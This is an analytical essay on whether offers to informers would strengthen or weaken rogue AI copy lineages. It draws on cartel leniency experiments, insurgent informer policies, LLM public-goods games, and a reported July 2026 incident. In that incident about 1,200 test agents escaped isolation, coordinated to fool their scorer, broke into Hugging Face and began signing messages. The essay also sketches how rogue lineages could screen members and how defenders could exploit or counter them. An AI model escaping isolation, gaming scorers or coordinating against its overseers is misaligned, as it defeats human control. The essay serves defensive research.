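| 0 | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 | 495,000 | 15,400 | 3% |
| 2 | 133,000 | 14,200 | 10% |
| 3 | 10,700 | 4,400 | 29% |
| 4 | 89 | 145 | 62% |

By the fifth generation, no flies are left. Choosiness is a great advantage throughout, and most of the last survivors have it, but it doesn't prevent extinction. As the wild population shrinks, the ratio of sterile to wild males rises from 9 to 1 to over 38,000 to 1.

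Now suppose the factory saves money by cutting its releases as the pest declines, keeping the ratio at 9 to 1. Ordinary females still halve in number each generation, but choosy ones multiply by about 1.5. The population stops falling after five generations, at around 117,000 females, and then recovers with nearly all of them choosy. The pressure is the same as before, but the outcome is the opposite because the programme cut its releases when it seemed to be winning.

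A coalition that planted impostors would therefore do better to keep their number constant while the lineage shrank. The comparison is limited, though, because a fly that refuses every mate leaves no offspring, but a lineage could stop admitting outsiders and still grow by copying the members it already trusts.

### How much resistance cost and how soon it came

These treatments differ in too many ways to compare fairly, but their results correspond to how easily the target could distinguish defective or sterile versions from normal ones.

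| Treatment | Resistance | How soon | What it cost the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective particles against VSV | Replicase copied them poorly | By day 34 | Very little |
| Engineered particles against an HIV-like virus | No sign of any | Over six months of follow-up | High, according to models |
| Defective particles against influenza in mice | None | Tested after 16 days | Unknown, but may need changes to all eight segments |
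| Cheaters in mouse burns | Not tested | | |
| Blocking a released enzyme | Stand-ins for resistant cells didn't spread | During one culture | Neighbours took the benefit |
| Sterile melon flies | Females reportedly refused them | Within the campaign | Unknown |

Within weeks, VSV evolved an easy way to discriminate. Muthupandiyan and Yin describe the contest as lopsided because the virus needs only one workable escape route, while the treatment has to withstand them all. *Virus-like Particles* notes that resistant forms have also appeared in other viruses, including rabies.

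The treatments that held up best either made evasion harmful to the target or denied the evader the benefit. Neither kind has yet been tested for as long as VSV, which was tested for five years, so some of the difference could be due to the shorter tests.

In some of these cases, resistance also fell far short of making the treatment backfire. VSV's resistance faded as the particles changed, and the melon fly disappeared despite its choosy females. In *Matryoshka Dolls of Virus Evolution*, Yin suggests that engineered particles could favour HIV variants with lower fitness, which would leave the survivors resistant but less of a threat.

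## Cartels and clandestine groups under offers to informers

Cartels are groups of firms that secretly agree to charge high prices instead of competing. Unlike viruses and flies, their members can read a public offer to inform on one another, and more than 50 countries and jurisdictions now make such offers through leniency programmes. The first member to confess and help convict the others escapes most or all of its penalty. Harrington and Chang (2015), in *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?*, describe cartel members queueing outside the Spanish competition authority a week before its programme opened in 2008, each hoping to be first.

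A firm in a cartel has an easier way out than a rogue AI copy, because it can carry on as an honest business after it confesses. Even so, offering leniency to cartel members who confess is the closest any government has come to a permanent policy of divide-and-rule against opponents who know the rules.

### What a confession is worth

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012), two firms set prices in each round. Each earns 100 points if both charge the competitive price of 3, and 180 if both charge 9. If one firm secretly drops to 7 while its rival stays at 9, it earns 296 and the rival earns 20.

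In each round, the authority has a 10 per cent chance of discovering the cartel and fining each firm 200. Under leniency, a firm that reports alone pays nothing and its rival pays the full fine. Under a reward scheme, the reporting firm also receives the rival's 200. After each round, the same two firms have an 85 per cent chance of meeting again, so they meet between six and seven times on average.

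The table shows the total a firm can expect over all those rounds, assuming that a cartel discovered by chance re-forms at once and that both firms compete after a betrayal.

| Rule | Keep the cartel going | Betray the rival, then compete | Suspicion at which betraying first is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 1,200 | 863 | 69% |
| Fines only | 1,067 | 778 | 66% |
| Leniency | 1,067 | 863 | 45% |
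| Rewards | 1,067 | 1,063 | 2% |

With fines only, a cheater still faces about 85 points of expected fines, because the authority may discover the old cartel. Leniency removes those expected fines. But under every rule, even the one that offers rewards, two firms that trusted each other completely would do better by staying loyal.

The offers mainly reduce how much suspicion a cartel can withstand. A firm that expects the cartel to last otherwise should betray first if its chance of being betrayed in the current round exceeds the threshold in the last column. (When both betray, each earns 171, and under leniency or rewards each pays half the fine.) Leniency lowers the threshold from 66 to 45 per cent. Rewards lower it to 2 per cent, so firms would have to be about 98 per cent sure of each other to keep colluding, and few conspirators can be that sure.

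### Fewer cartels, higher prices

Bigoni and colleagues ran their sessions in Stockholm and Rome in 2007 with 390 people, each playing one firm under a single rule. Two players counted as a cartel if both agreed to discuss prices, though neither had to charge the agreed price. Where the rule allowed reports, a player could report the cartel secretly before seeing the rival's price or openly afterwards.

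| Rule | Pairs in a cartel | Members who undercut the agreed price | Average cartel price | Average price overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 96% | 56% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Fines only | 58% | 42% | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| Leniency | 26% | 37% | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| Rewards | 23% | 78% | 5.3 | 4.0 |

Leniency made cartels much rarer, but the remaining ones were more stable and charged more than cartels that faced no penalties. The two effects roughly cancelled, so customers paid about as much as they would have with no enforcement. Counting cartels alone would therefore greatly overstate how much leniency helped customers.

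The cartel price of 7.0 under leniency overstates the difference from fines. A reported betrayal ended the cartel under leniency, so the cartel price excluded the price war that followed, whereas under fines it often included such price wars. In the first round in which a pair discussed prices, the average price was 5.9 without penalties, 7.0 with fines and 6.7 with leniency.

Part of the increase came from a change in who joined cartels. Without penalties, 27 per cent of players chose a price of 4 or less at the start of a new cartel, apparently because they had joined only to cheat. With fines or leniency, between 16 and 17 per cent did. But among players who started at 5 or more, the share charging above 7 also rose, from 34 per cent without penalties to 65 per cent with fines and 44 per cent with leniency. Having fewer cheats can't account for all of that, so Bigoni and colleagues looked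 for changes in behaviour.

When cartels faced fines, players used the law to police each other. When only the rival had cheated, 29 per cent of the betrayed players reported the cartel openly, even though they had to pay the full fine themselves. In Rome, the average cartel price was 3.6 in a version without reporting, compared with 5.0 in the ordinary version. Players also punished cheats they would never meet again, so protecting future profits can't have been their only motive.

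A rogue lineage could use defenders in the same way. If the coalition deleted every copy it caught, Birch could threaten to hand over any member that hoarded computing power and leave the punishment to the coalition. The promise to spare captured copies makes that threat much weaker.

Under leniency, by contrast, 70 per cent of cheats reported secretly in the same round, which left their rivals no way to punish them. This made betrayal more tempting, but the pair then almost never formed another cartel, and prices stayed close to the competitive level. Players who betrayed an established partner earned an average of 119 points per round afterwards, compared with 160 under fines. Bigoni and colleagues suspect that players foresaw this loss and stayed loyal.

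In an earlier experiment, Hinloopen and Soetevent found that leniency made surviving cartels less stable and lowered their prices. Their players stayed in the same group of three and couldn't report before prices became public. Both experiments used students in very simple markets, so I would put more weight on the disagreement than on either result. It suggests that whether the remaining groups hold together better may depend on details such as when a member can inform and whether it will need its old partners again.

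### When informers were paid

Rewards broke up nearly all the cartels. Players formed 120, and members reported 118 of them in the first round. Only one lasted the remaining seven rounds. Average prices were lower than under any other rule, including the one with no penalties. In terms of the argument over drug doses, leniency was a moderate dose that left resistant cartels behind, while the reward was strong enough to work on almost all of them.

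Under the reward rule, players proposed many of the cartels just to undercut their rival, report the cartel and collect the money. Some practitioners had worried that conspirators would take turns collecting rewards, but no pair did, perhaps because players could exchange only prices and not plans. Bigoni and colleagues note that an authority can prevent this by keeping the reward well below the fines that the other members pay. The coalition in the invented case collects no fines, so it would need another safeguard. It might reward only reports of lineages that existed before the offer, so that a copy couldn't found a new lineage just to report it and collect the reward.

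### Cartels that nobody discovers

Experimenters can see every cartel in a laboratory, but a competition authority sees only those it catches, so the number of convictions can be a very misleading guide to whether a policy works. If there are 100 cartels and the authority catches 10 per cent, it convicts 10. If a new policy halves the number of cartels and doubles the chance of catching each one, the authority still convicts 10.

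Harrington and Chang (2009), in *Modeling the Birth and Death of Cartels*, looked for a better measure. In their model, industries differ in how much a firm gains by cheating. A cartel ends when market conditions make cheating too tempting or when the authority catches it. If it withstands temptation with probability H in each period and the authority catches it with probability σ, its average length is

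1 / (1 − (1 − σ) × H).

When σ = 0.05, a solid cartel with H = 0.95 lasts about 10.3 periods on average, and a shaky one with H = 0.60 lasts about 2.3. If half the cartels are of each kind, the average is 6.3. If tougher enforcement then makes the shaky ones impossible to sustain, they collapse at once, and the average among the rest jumps to about 10. Later it falls again, because the authority is also catching solid cartels sooner. At σ = 0.10, with H unchanged, they last only 6.9 periods on average.

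Harrington and Chang treat a short-run increase in the duration of discovered cartels as a sign that the policy is working, because this sorting means that the weak cartels have gone. They found the same short-run increase when they added leniency to the model, though the long-run effect could be an increase or a decrease. Similarly, if defenders noticed that the remaining rogue lineages were unusually durable, that alone wouldn't show that their offers had backfired.

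Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used a different model to study the full set of indictments and information reports that US authorities issued against cartels over 20 years. Cartel discoveries peaked after the United States made its leniency programme more generous in 1993, then fell. Miller's results are consistent with leniency both exposing existing cartels and deterring new ones. Brenner found no significant increase in deterrence under the European programme of 1996.

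American discoveries could also have later fallen for a less comforting reason, which is that the programme had left mainly cartels whose members never confess. Miller's interpretation is simpler, and the experiment's result on the number of cartels is consistent with it. But we can't learn from indictments what undiscovered cartels charge, and the experiment's unfavourable result was on prices.

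### Confessions that distract the investigators

Harrington and Chang's later model accounts for investigators' limited time, which the earlier one left out. Confessions come mostly from cartels that are already collapsing. Of 110 European cases in which a firm received leniency between 1996 and 2012, only 13 involved an application before the cartel had ended. Processing the other confessions punished people but did not shut down any cartels, and it used staff who could have been pursuing active ones.

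Let λ be the work a confession requires, as a fraction of the work in an ordinary case, and let m be the chance that the authority would have discovered and investigated a given cartel without leniency. A collapsed cartel takes an average of m cases' worth of work without leniency and λ with it. If λ is greater than m, leniency adds work and the authority wins fewer of its other cases. For example, if m = 0.2, leniency adds work even when a confession halves the work of a case (λ = 0.5). When λ is greater than m and penalties are too low to deter anyone, the programme increases the number of cartels.

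Leniency for informers hurts unstable cartels, because their members know that a collapse will set off a race to confess. Members of the most stable cartels hardly worry about such a race, so those cartels gain if investigators are busy elsewhere. In numerical examples, leniency made the least stable cartels collapse sooner and the most stable ones last longer.

Offers to informers could backfire this way even without competition for servers. Ash's informers could swamp the coalition with addresses that were about to go dead anyway, while Cedar, which produces no informers, went unexamined. The remedies are mostly administrative. Harrington and Chang recommend handling confessions quickly, keeping penalties high, and increasing the authority's budget, rather than cutting it, when leniency is introduced. They also show that leniency is safe where there was hardly any enforcement before, because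 it has little to displace.

Firms can also exploit such a programme. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall (2015), in *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders*, consider firms that collude on several products under rules that link leniency across them. Such rules can make a conviction more likely for the first product investigated but less likely for later ones. Firms may then set up "sacrificial cartels" in unimportant products and confess to those to protect their cartels in valuable ones. Birch could likewise surrender a few expendable copies, along with addresses that are genuine but worthless. The coalition would do better to judge an informer by how much its information hurt the lineage than by whether the information was true.

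### The IRA's cells and its security unit

Clandestine armed groups kill informers, which firms seldom do. The Provisional IRA, which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, originally organised itself like an army, in companies and battalions. Members often knew one another, so one prisoner who talked could identify many others. In December 1977, Irish police arrested a senior leader and found a staff report that blamed losses on volunteers breaking down during detention. It recommended small cells and training in resisting interrogation.

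The IRA's leaders adopted this change deliberately. They wrote down a diagnosis of the problem and proposed a new structure, without waiting for the leakier units to disappear. They were responding to pressure from interrogation, not from rewards. The authorities made large public offers in the early 1980s, giving immunity or reduced sentences to "supergrasses", members who testified against dozens of former comrades. The IRA responded with threats and offered an amnesty to informers who withdrew their evidence, and many did. Courts also came to distrust the testimony. In 1986, appeal judges quashed 18 convictions that had rested on the word of a single supergrass, Christopher Black.

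Some sorting may also have happened within the IRA. The brigade in rural south Armagh, where members relied on family and neighbours, was reputed to be the hardest to infiltrate. It carried out the 1979 Warrenpoint ambush, which killed 18 soldiers, and later played a large part in the bombing of England. If work moved to the units that leaked least, the offers and arrests would have concentrated the IRA's capacity in its most cohesive units, even if no unit changed its habits.

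Cells limit what any one informer can reveal, but the group still has to find its informers. The IRA gave this job to an internal security unit, which vetted recruits, investigated failed operations and interrogated suspects, many of whom it killed. This work required the unit's members to learn names and plans from across the organisation, so one unit held the information that the cells were meant to keep separate.

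The British army had an agent, code-named Stakeknife, inside the IRA's internal security unit. The 2024 interim report of Operation Kenova, an independent police investigation into his activities, rejected claims that he had saved hundreds of lives and put the number between the high single figures and the low double figures. It concluded that his work had probably led to more lives being lost than saved. The security forces had let some preventable killings go ahead, partly because a rescue might have exposed their agents.

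Corrupting the guards gave the defenders excellent information but made them complicit in the guards' actions. A coalition that bribed one of Birch's guards would face the same choice each time Birch planned a fraud. It could warn the victims and risk losing the guard, or stay silent and share the blame.

Policing also harmed people who had betrayed nobody. In 1972, before the security unit existed, the IRA abducted and killed Jean McConville, a widowed mother of ten, and later claimed she had been an informer. Northern Ireland's Police Ombudsman reported in 2006 that there was no evidence she had ever been one. An informer inside a security unit has reason to encourage such mistakes, because each false conviction draws suspicion away from the real source. A honeybee colony can replace an egg that its workers destroy by mistake, but an organisation that kills loyal members also scares away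 recruits and the neighbours who shelter it.

It is hard to say whether the reorganised IRA did more harm. Deaths in the conflict fell from about 300 in 1976 to fewer than 120 in 1977 and never returned to the earlier level, but the drop came too early for the new cells to have caused much of it. The IRA kept fighting for nearly two more decades, and historians still disagree about how far infiltration pushed it towards a ceasefire.

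### Mafia witnesses in Italy

In 1991, Italy passed a law that offered protection and shorter sentences to mafia members who testified. *Accomplice Witnesses and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino et al., 2014) compared Italian data from before and after the law. The results suggest that the law improved prosecution and strengthened deterrence, and that it worked better where the courts were more efficient. An offer to informers is worth little if the trial takes years, and the value of the coalition's offer would similarly depend on how quickly it could act on an address it was given.

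The Sicilian mafia, Cosa Nostra, first tried to stop its members from talking by terrorising their families. In 1993 it kidnapped the young son of Santino Di Matteo, who had become a witness, and in 1996 it murdered the boy. Witnesses kept coming forward, and by 1996 Italy was protecting more than a thousand. Cosa Nostra's leaders then cut back on spectacular killings and told fewer people about each decision. This again looks like deliberate reorganisation, and it left the group less violent. Mafia killings in Italy fell steeply during the 1990s.

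The 'Ndrangheta, a rival organisation in Calabria, is the best support for the backfire claim among these cases. Its clans are built around blood relatives, so a witness often has to testify against a father or a brother, and for many years far fewer of its members testified than Cosa Nostra's. While prosecutors were dismantling much of Cosa Nostra's leadership, the 'Ndrangheta became Italy's most powerful mafia and a major importer of cocaine.

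That sequence resembles competitive release, with a cohesive group growing as a looser one declined. But the 'Ndrangheta also had good connections with South American suppliers, and Italian prosecutors were concentrating on Sicily after the murders of two leading judges in 1992. The distraction that Harrington and Chang describe could explain its growth just as well as the removal of a competitor could. Family loyalty did not hold for ever either. In 2018, a member of the powerful Mancuso clan began to testify against his relatives, and in 2023 a court convicted more than 200 people in a trial that drew on evidence from him and other witnesses.

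### Groups that demand sacrifice

Berman and Laitin (2008), in *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods*, use the economics of clubs to explain why some religious groups are especially good at attacks that a single informer could ruin. Groups such as Hamas and Hezbollah provide members with schools, welfare and mutual aid where the state provides little. In return they expect large sacrifices, such as years of unpaid religious study. These sacrifices keep out people who want the benefits but aren't committed, and leave members with fewer prospects elsewhere.

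An invented example shows how an offer to informers interferes with this. Suppose a committed recruit values membership at 10 and an opportunist values it at 3. Requiring a sacrifice of 5 keeps the opportunist out. If the government then offers 4 for information, joining and informing is worth 7 to the opportunist, who now joins. The group can raise the sacrifice to 8, which only the committed will accept. But if the offer rises above 7, any sacrifice large enough to keep opportunists out will also drive away the committed.

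A modest offer to informers therefore makes a group stricter, and a very generous one defeats its screening. Strictness reduces what even committed recruits gain by joining, so some will stay away. This is also why groups of this kind tend to be small.

Berman and Laitin found that the groups in the Middle East that provided such services also carried out more lethal attacks. Their explanation is that a government will pay more to learn of an attack on a more important target, so only a group whose members resist large offers can attempt one. This is more direct evidence than the cartel experiment that cohesion can make a group more dangerous. However, the comparison covers only a few groups, and they built their schools and charities for reasons that had little to do with informers. It can show what kind of group would remain after sorting, but not that offers made the groups strict.

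Rogue copies would find it harder to screen one another by demanding sacrifices, because a sacrifice acceptable to one copy is probably acceptable to all its near-identical siblings and so wouldn't separate the loyal from the rest. A lineage could still use sacrifice to remove its members' option to defect. It might require each new member to commit a crime that the coalition had said it would never forgive, which would make the offer worthless to that member. The coalition could preserve the option by promising to spare informers whatever they had done, but it would then have to honour that promise to copies that had done serious harm.

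## How AI agents verify and sanction one another

In the cartel experiment, some betrayed players paid a full fine so that the cheat would be fined too. A lineage like Birch also needs members that will accept a loss to police the others. Researchers have used games to test whether AI agents will do this. An incident in July 2026 also showed how more than a thousand agents dealt with one another when nobody had set the rules.

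### Paying to punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models play a public goods game for 15 rounds, in groups of seven agents that ran the same model. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally among the pool's members.

Before contributing, each agent joined one of two institutions, each with its own pool. Members of the sanctioning institution could spend up to 20 extra tokens on one another. Each token spent on rewarding others gave them one token, and each token spent on punishing others took three from them. Members of the other institution could not reward or punish. All the agents saw what everyone had contributed, but the experimenters changed the names every round and allowed no messages.

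If all seven agents share a pool, an agent that contributes 20 tokens gets back only 20 × 1.6 / 7 ≈ 4.6, so it would save about 15.4 by contributing nothing. If each of the other six spent one token on punishing it, it would lose 18, which is more than it saved. Rewards could also remove the incentive to contribute nothing, but the others would have to give each contributor 15.4 tokens every round and withhold them from agents that didn't contribute. An agent that didn't give rewards would save 15.4 tokens a round, while one that left punishment to the others would save a single token, and only when another agent cheated.

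The table compares some of the models with people who played a similar game in a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. Free-riders are agents that contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning institution | Punishments per reward | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | Not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
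| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high setting | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

People punished more than they rewarded, and every model did the reverse. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understood deterrence. But Llama's agents had no free-riders to punish, so their low use of punishment is weak evidence of how they would treat one.

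The models that did worst were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. One o1-mini agent wrote that, where nobody could impose sanctions, it would earn most by contributing nothing. It was playing against six copies of its own model, but the prompts called the others only "participants". Shared weights weren't enough to make these copies restrain themselves, though they might have behaved differently if the prompts had told them whom they were playing.

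The o3-mini result shows that policing can destroy more than cooperation produces. With an average contribution of 12.6 tokens, each agent would have ended a round with 40 + 0.6 × 12.6 = 47.6 tokens without punishment. The agents averaged 37, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed. Rewards only transfer tokens between agents, but each punishment token destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. The shortfall of 10.6 tokens therefore implies about 2.6 punishment tokens per agent per round.

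That is a loss of 22 per cent. In Ash and Birch's model, a policing burden of about this size raised the break-even point from 13 to 25 per cent, so only fairly strong offers would favour a lineage that policed itself this clumsily. However, the experimenters ran this version of o3-mini only once, so the loss may reflect an unlucky group.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and later models have long surpassed them. Monitoring also took no effort in the game, because every agent could see every contribution. No outsider offered the agents anything for defecting. The game therefore tested whether agents would sanction those they already knew had cheated, which is only part of what Birch would have to do.

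### Programs that stole less without guards

Cheating can also decline without policing. Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, simulated 16,384 programs that each started as 32 random bytes of machine code. Each round joined the programs in pairs, and both programs in a pair could read and write all 64 bytes. A program reproduced by writing its own code over its partner's. The programs had no built-in command for this, so the ability had to evolve.

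Every program received 24 units of energy per round and used one for each instruction. Programs ran in pairs, and each program's chance of executing the next instruction equalled its share of the pair's energy, so the one with more energy ran faster. One instruction let a program steal energy, but a fifth of the stolen energy was lost. Suppose a program uses 11 units to copy itself, the minimum in this system, and a thief takes 16. The changes in a program's energy are then as follows.

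| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program doesn't steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the programs had no memory of earlier partners. Stealing still fell to low levels in most versions, even when the simulation paired programs at random. Thieves drained the energy that both paired programs needed for copying, while programs that didn't steal saved energy and ran faster in later rounds. In one recorded case, a program used this speed to stop a thief partway through and overwrite it.

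These programs reproduced by overwriting their partners, honest ones as well as thieves. They hadn't evolved any way to identify thieves, so overwriting one wasn't punishment. Jha and colleagues say that "cooperation" here means only that a program avoids wasteful theft.

Some thieves also survived. When the researchers made stealing easier to evolve, thieves made up between 8 and 31 per cent of the population on average, depending on how much they took at a time. The amount of energy each theft wasted made little difference. In another test, programs could give energy away as well as steal it, and the richer member of each pair always ran first. Stealing became common in one version of that test.

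A simpler model helps explain these results. Thieves took over if the theft happened before the program with more energy won the right to copy itself, and cooperators took over if it happened afterwards. Timing might matter in the same way for informers that the coalition rewarded with computing power. An immediate reward would help them make more copies than their siblings in the next round, while a reward after that round would come too late.

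However, the main reason thieves failed wouldn't apply to informers who accept defection offers. Two thieves each get 13 − 9.8 = 3.2 fewer units than two honest programs, because they are dividing a shrinking supply. A defection offer brings in resources from outside, so an offer of more than 3.2 units per round would cancel that disadvantage. The simulation therefore gives some reason to expect hoarding to limit itself inside a lineage that depends on shared servers, but no reason to expect the same of informing.

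When some places received much more energy than others, programs that met random partners stayed simple and held little energy, while those that met only their neighbours became more complex and kept more. This agrees with the bacterial evidence that separate sites can hold cooperative groups together. But the programs could freely rewrite one another, and most rogue copies would not be able to rewrite their siblings' code.

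### The agents on the message board

The largest record of AI agents organising themselves comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models on hacking tasks. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but many found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, describes what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. About 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

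OpenAI had started each of these agents, and each had its own task and a limited budget for working on it, so they weren't a rogue lineage. But they are the closest real counterpart to the copies in Birch, because about 95 per cent of them ran the same internal research model. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

The agents also had a common interest, since roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to complete in the permitted way, and many agents looked for a method of fooling the automated scorer that would work for everyone. An agent could post a discovery on the board and still use it, whereas in the public goods game each token an agent kept was one its partners couldn't share. This may be why METR noticed no free-riding among these agents, unlike among the copies of o1-mini. Training is another possible reason, since one researcher told the investigators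 that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. One agent with a large budget became a coordinator and, during its active periods, sent about a tenth of all assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work from this coordinator, directly or through others.

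### Holds and vetoes

The agents soon developed rules for managing shared work. A member could claim ownership of a task, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one team, only one agent had permission to write to a shared store. When an important file disappeared from the store and that agent didn't answer, a second agent weighed breaking the rule against leaving the file missing, checked how long a teammate had waited in a similar situation, and announced a countdown. Nobody objected, so it replaced the file. The first agent later returned and thanked it for taking over.

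Agents also broke these rules. One complained that many others were ignoring a hold. Another proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. A third found that somebody had changed its work despite a hold, suspected a reckless or malicious colleague, and planned to undo the change and post a veto. It didn't propose any penalty for the colleague.

Vetoes could work without penalties. One agent asked for consent before emailing an outside researcher, another vetoed the email as improper contact, and the first agent obeyed. The vetoing agent was itself deeply involved in the break-in, so the rule could work among agents that weren't generally law-abiding, as long as the first agent was willing to ask. An informer wouldn't ask for consent, so a lineage whose rules worked like this would have little to stop one.

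### Volunteers and recruiters

Some of the agents' experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent running them. One volunteer announced a test that might shut it down permanently, then stopped posting. The others grew worried over the next ten minutes and eventually warned everyone not to repeat the test.

The coordinator often appointed recruiters to find volunteers among agents that had little budget left. Agents that had come across their answer by an improper route were also candidates. They called themselves "poisoned", because they believed the scorer would fail them whatever they did. (The belief was apparently mistaken, since OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that checked for this.)

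Agents that recruited others for destructive tests could be insistent. One agent promised to run such a test and then tried to put it off for two hours. A second agent told it to honour its commitment, arguing that it was poisoned and so had no score to lose, and that the information would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent mentioned in its reasoning a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but it seems to have decided to run the test. A third agent, with a very large budget left, also hesitated until others urged it on. It concluded that its prospects were probably near zero already.

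No agent had to take part. The agent that first suggested one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own version minutes before it would have finished, because it judged that the danger to its task outweighed the benefit to the group. METR reports no complaints from the other agents, though they would have had little time to make any.

Most of these volunteers gave up less than it seems, though their sacrifices resemble the loyalty of Cedar's members. An AI classifier looked at 100 agents that joined the break-in during its busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in learning about the scorer, while only 21 were interested in helping their peers or returning favours. An agent that thinks its own task is hopeless gives up little by helping the others, and would give up just as little by informing on them. A coalition looking for defectors could therefore approach the same agents the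 recruiters did. In this case OpenAI could have offered them something the board couldn't, such as a fair chance at a new task.

### Agents that refused, and the missing informers

At least one agent declined to take part in the break-in after working out that another agent was probably behind some suspicious activity and judging it malicious. A second agent kept going but avoided one especially harmful step on ethical grounds. But of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the break-in began, more than 90 per cent joined, and many recognised that it was outside their task.

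METR's report describes no retaliation against agents that refused, such as cutting off their access, information or help. Agents that wavered did face arguments and appeals to their promises.

No agent alerted a human either. METR's search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it, but some thought it wasn't their task and others saw no way to do it. Some agents took their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

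If the 1,200 agents had decided independently, finding no informers among them would suggest with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one agent in 400 would inform. But nearly all of them ran the same model in similar circumstances, so their choices were closer to one decision repeated many times. The agents also had no offer to defect when they decided.

### What the investigators could check

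The evidence that no agent punished another is weaker than it appears. METR ran twelve systematic searches over about 1,300 transcripts for things such as deception, team structures, helping peers and alerting humans. None was specifically for punishment or for how agents treated those that refused. The investigators also had little time to read the results on team structures.

OpenAI limited METR's investigation to seven questions about a short period. This excluded similar message boards that agents had used since May and the further compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not ask how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They also could not run the research model responsible for most of the activity, so they could not test how it would behave under other conditions.

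OpenAI could also remove any information that wasn't public. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and METR paraphrased the rest. METR says the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the gaps it points out. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. It acknowledges that it made some drafting choices partly to keep companies willing to invite investigators, but it stands by its findings.

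A more important weakness here is that AI did most of the reading. The investigators had six days on site, and many transcripts ran to millions of words, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and METR can't rule out that it lied. It might therefore have described bullying as teamwork. The agents had also falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts, though the cases METR found were obvious tests.

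Counts of messages and posted keys are more trustworthy than summaries of motives, because the investigators could check them against the board itself.

### How the agents began to sign their messages

Anyone could post to the board under any name. Around 07:00 UTC on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had mixed up two names, posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. In reasoning that OpenAI shared with METR, another agent noted the risk of deliberate impersonation: "Shared board unauthenticated, names can be posted by anyone."

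At 07:33, an agent called CDA23 posted a public key and began signing its messages. The sender of a signed message produces the signature with a key it keeps private, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature is genuine. Other agents checked CDA23's first signature, and one replied that it had verified the message and would hold off as requested.

By 09:50, at least 19 agents had posted keys. They sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day, 90 of them from CDA23. That is a tiny fraction of the board's traffic, but signing began only on the last day METR covered, after most of the agents had stopped running. Agents also didn't need to sign every message. One decided to sign only when authorising or acknowledging an important action, where a forged message would do the most damage.

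The scheme's signatures could show that two messages came from the same sender, but nothing tied the first key to a particular agent, so an impostor that claimed a name early enough could have kept it. At least one agent also apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature. If rogue copies were equally careless, defenders could sometimes fool them with a message that only looked signed.

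Personal mailboxes had spread on the same board three days earlier, but more slowly than signing. The first mailbox, set up on 9 July, received no messages. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of it, reinvented the idea because the main list had become too long. The first clear case the investigators found of one agent copying the convention from another came roughly eight hours after that. Nineteen agents adopted signing in a little over two hours, just after a visible failure had shown everyone why they needed it.

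### Adoption without selection

This is the best evidence so far that AI agents can adopt verification deliberately. About four days after the board's first message, the agents noticed a problem, introduced a remedy and copied it from one another within hours. The practice spread without any of them having to leave descendants. The agents weren't unusually capable by the standards of late 2026, so a rogue lineage could probably do the same.

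Sorting can't explain why the agents began signing. A large share of them stopped running at once early on 12 July, probably because something outside shut them down, and signing appeared among the rest a day later. But no agent is known to have been signing before the shutdown, so signing can't be what kept the remaining agents running. METR also found that two batches of agents with different starting times stopped at the same moment, which suggests that the cause had nothing to do with how the agents treated one another.

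The agents adopted signing in response to an honest mistake and a fear of forged messages. Nobody had made them an offer to defect, so some rogue lineages might likewise check signatures before the coalition made its first offer.

Signing also wouldn't have stopped an informer, because a genuine member would still have a valid key. METR doesn't describe the agents monitoring or punishing one another. The incident supports the claim that agents can quickly learn to keep out impostors, but it doesn't show whether they would later police real members once someone was rewarding those members for leaving.

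Signing outlasted the agents that began it. After 13 July, a later group found the board, adopted the practice and sent many more signed messages. Erasing a lineage's written records might help defenders only for a while. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the system that held an earlier message board, which deleted everything on the board, but a different set of agents started a new one two days later.
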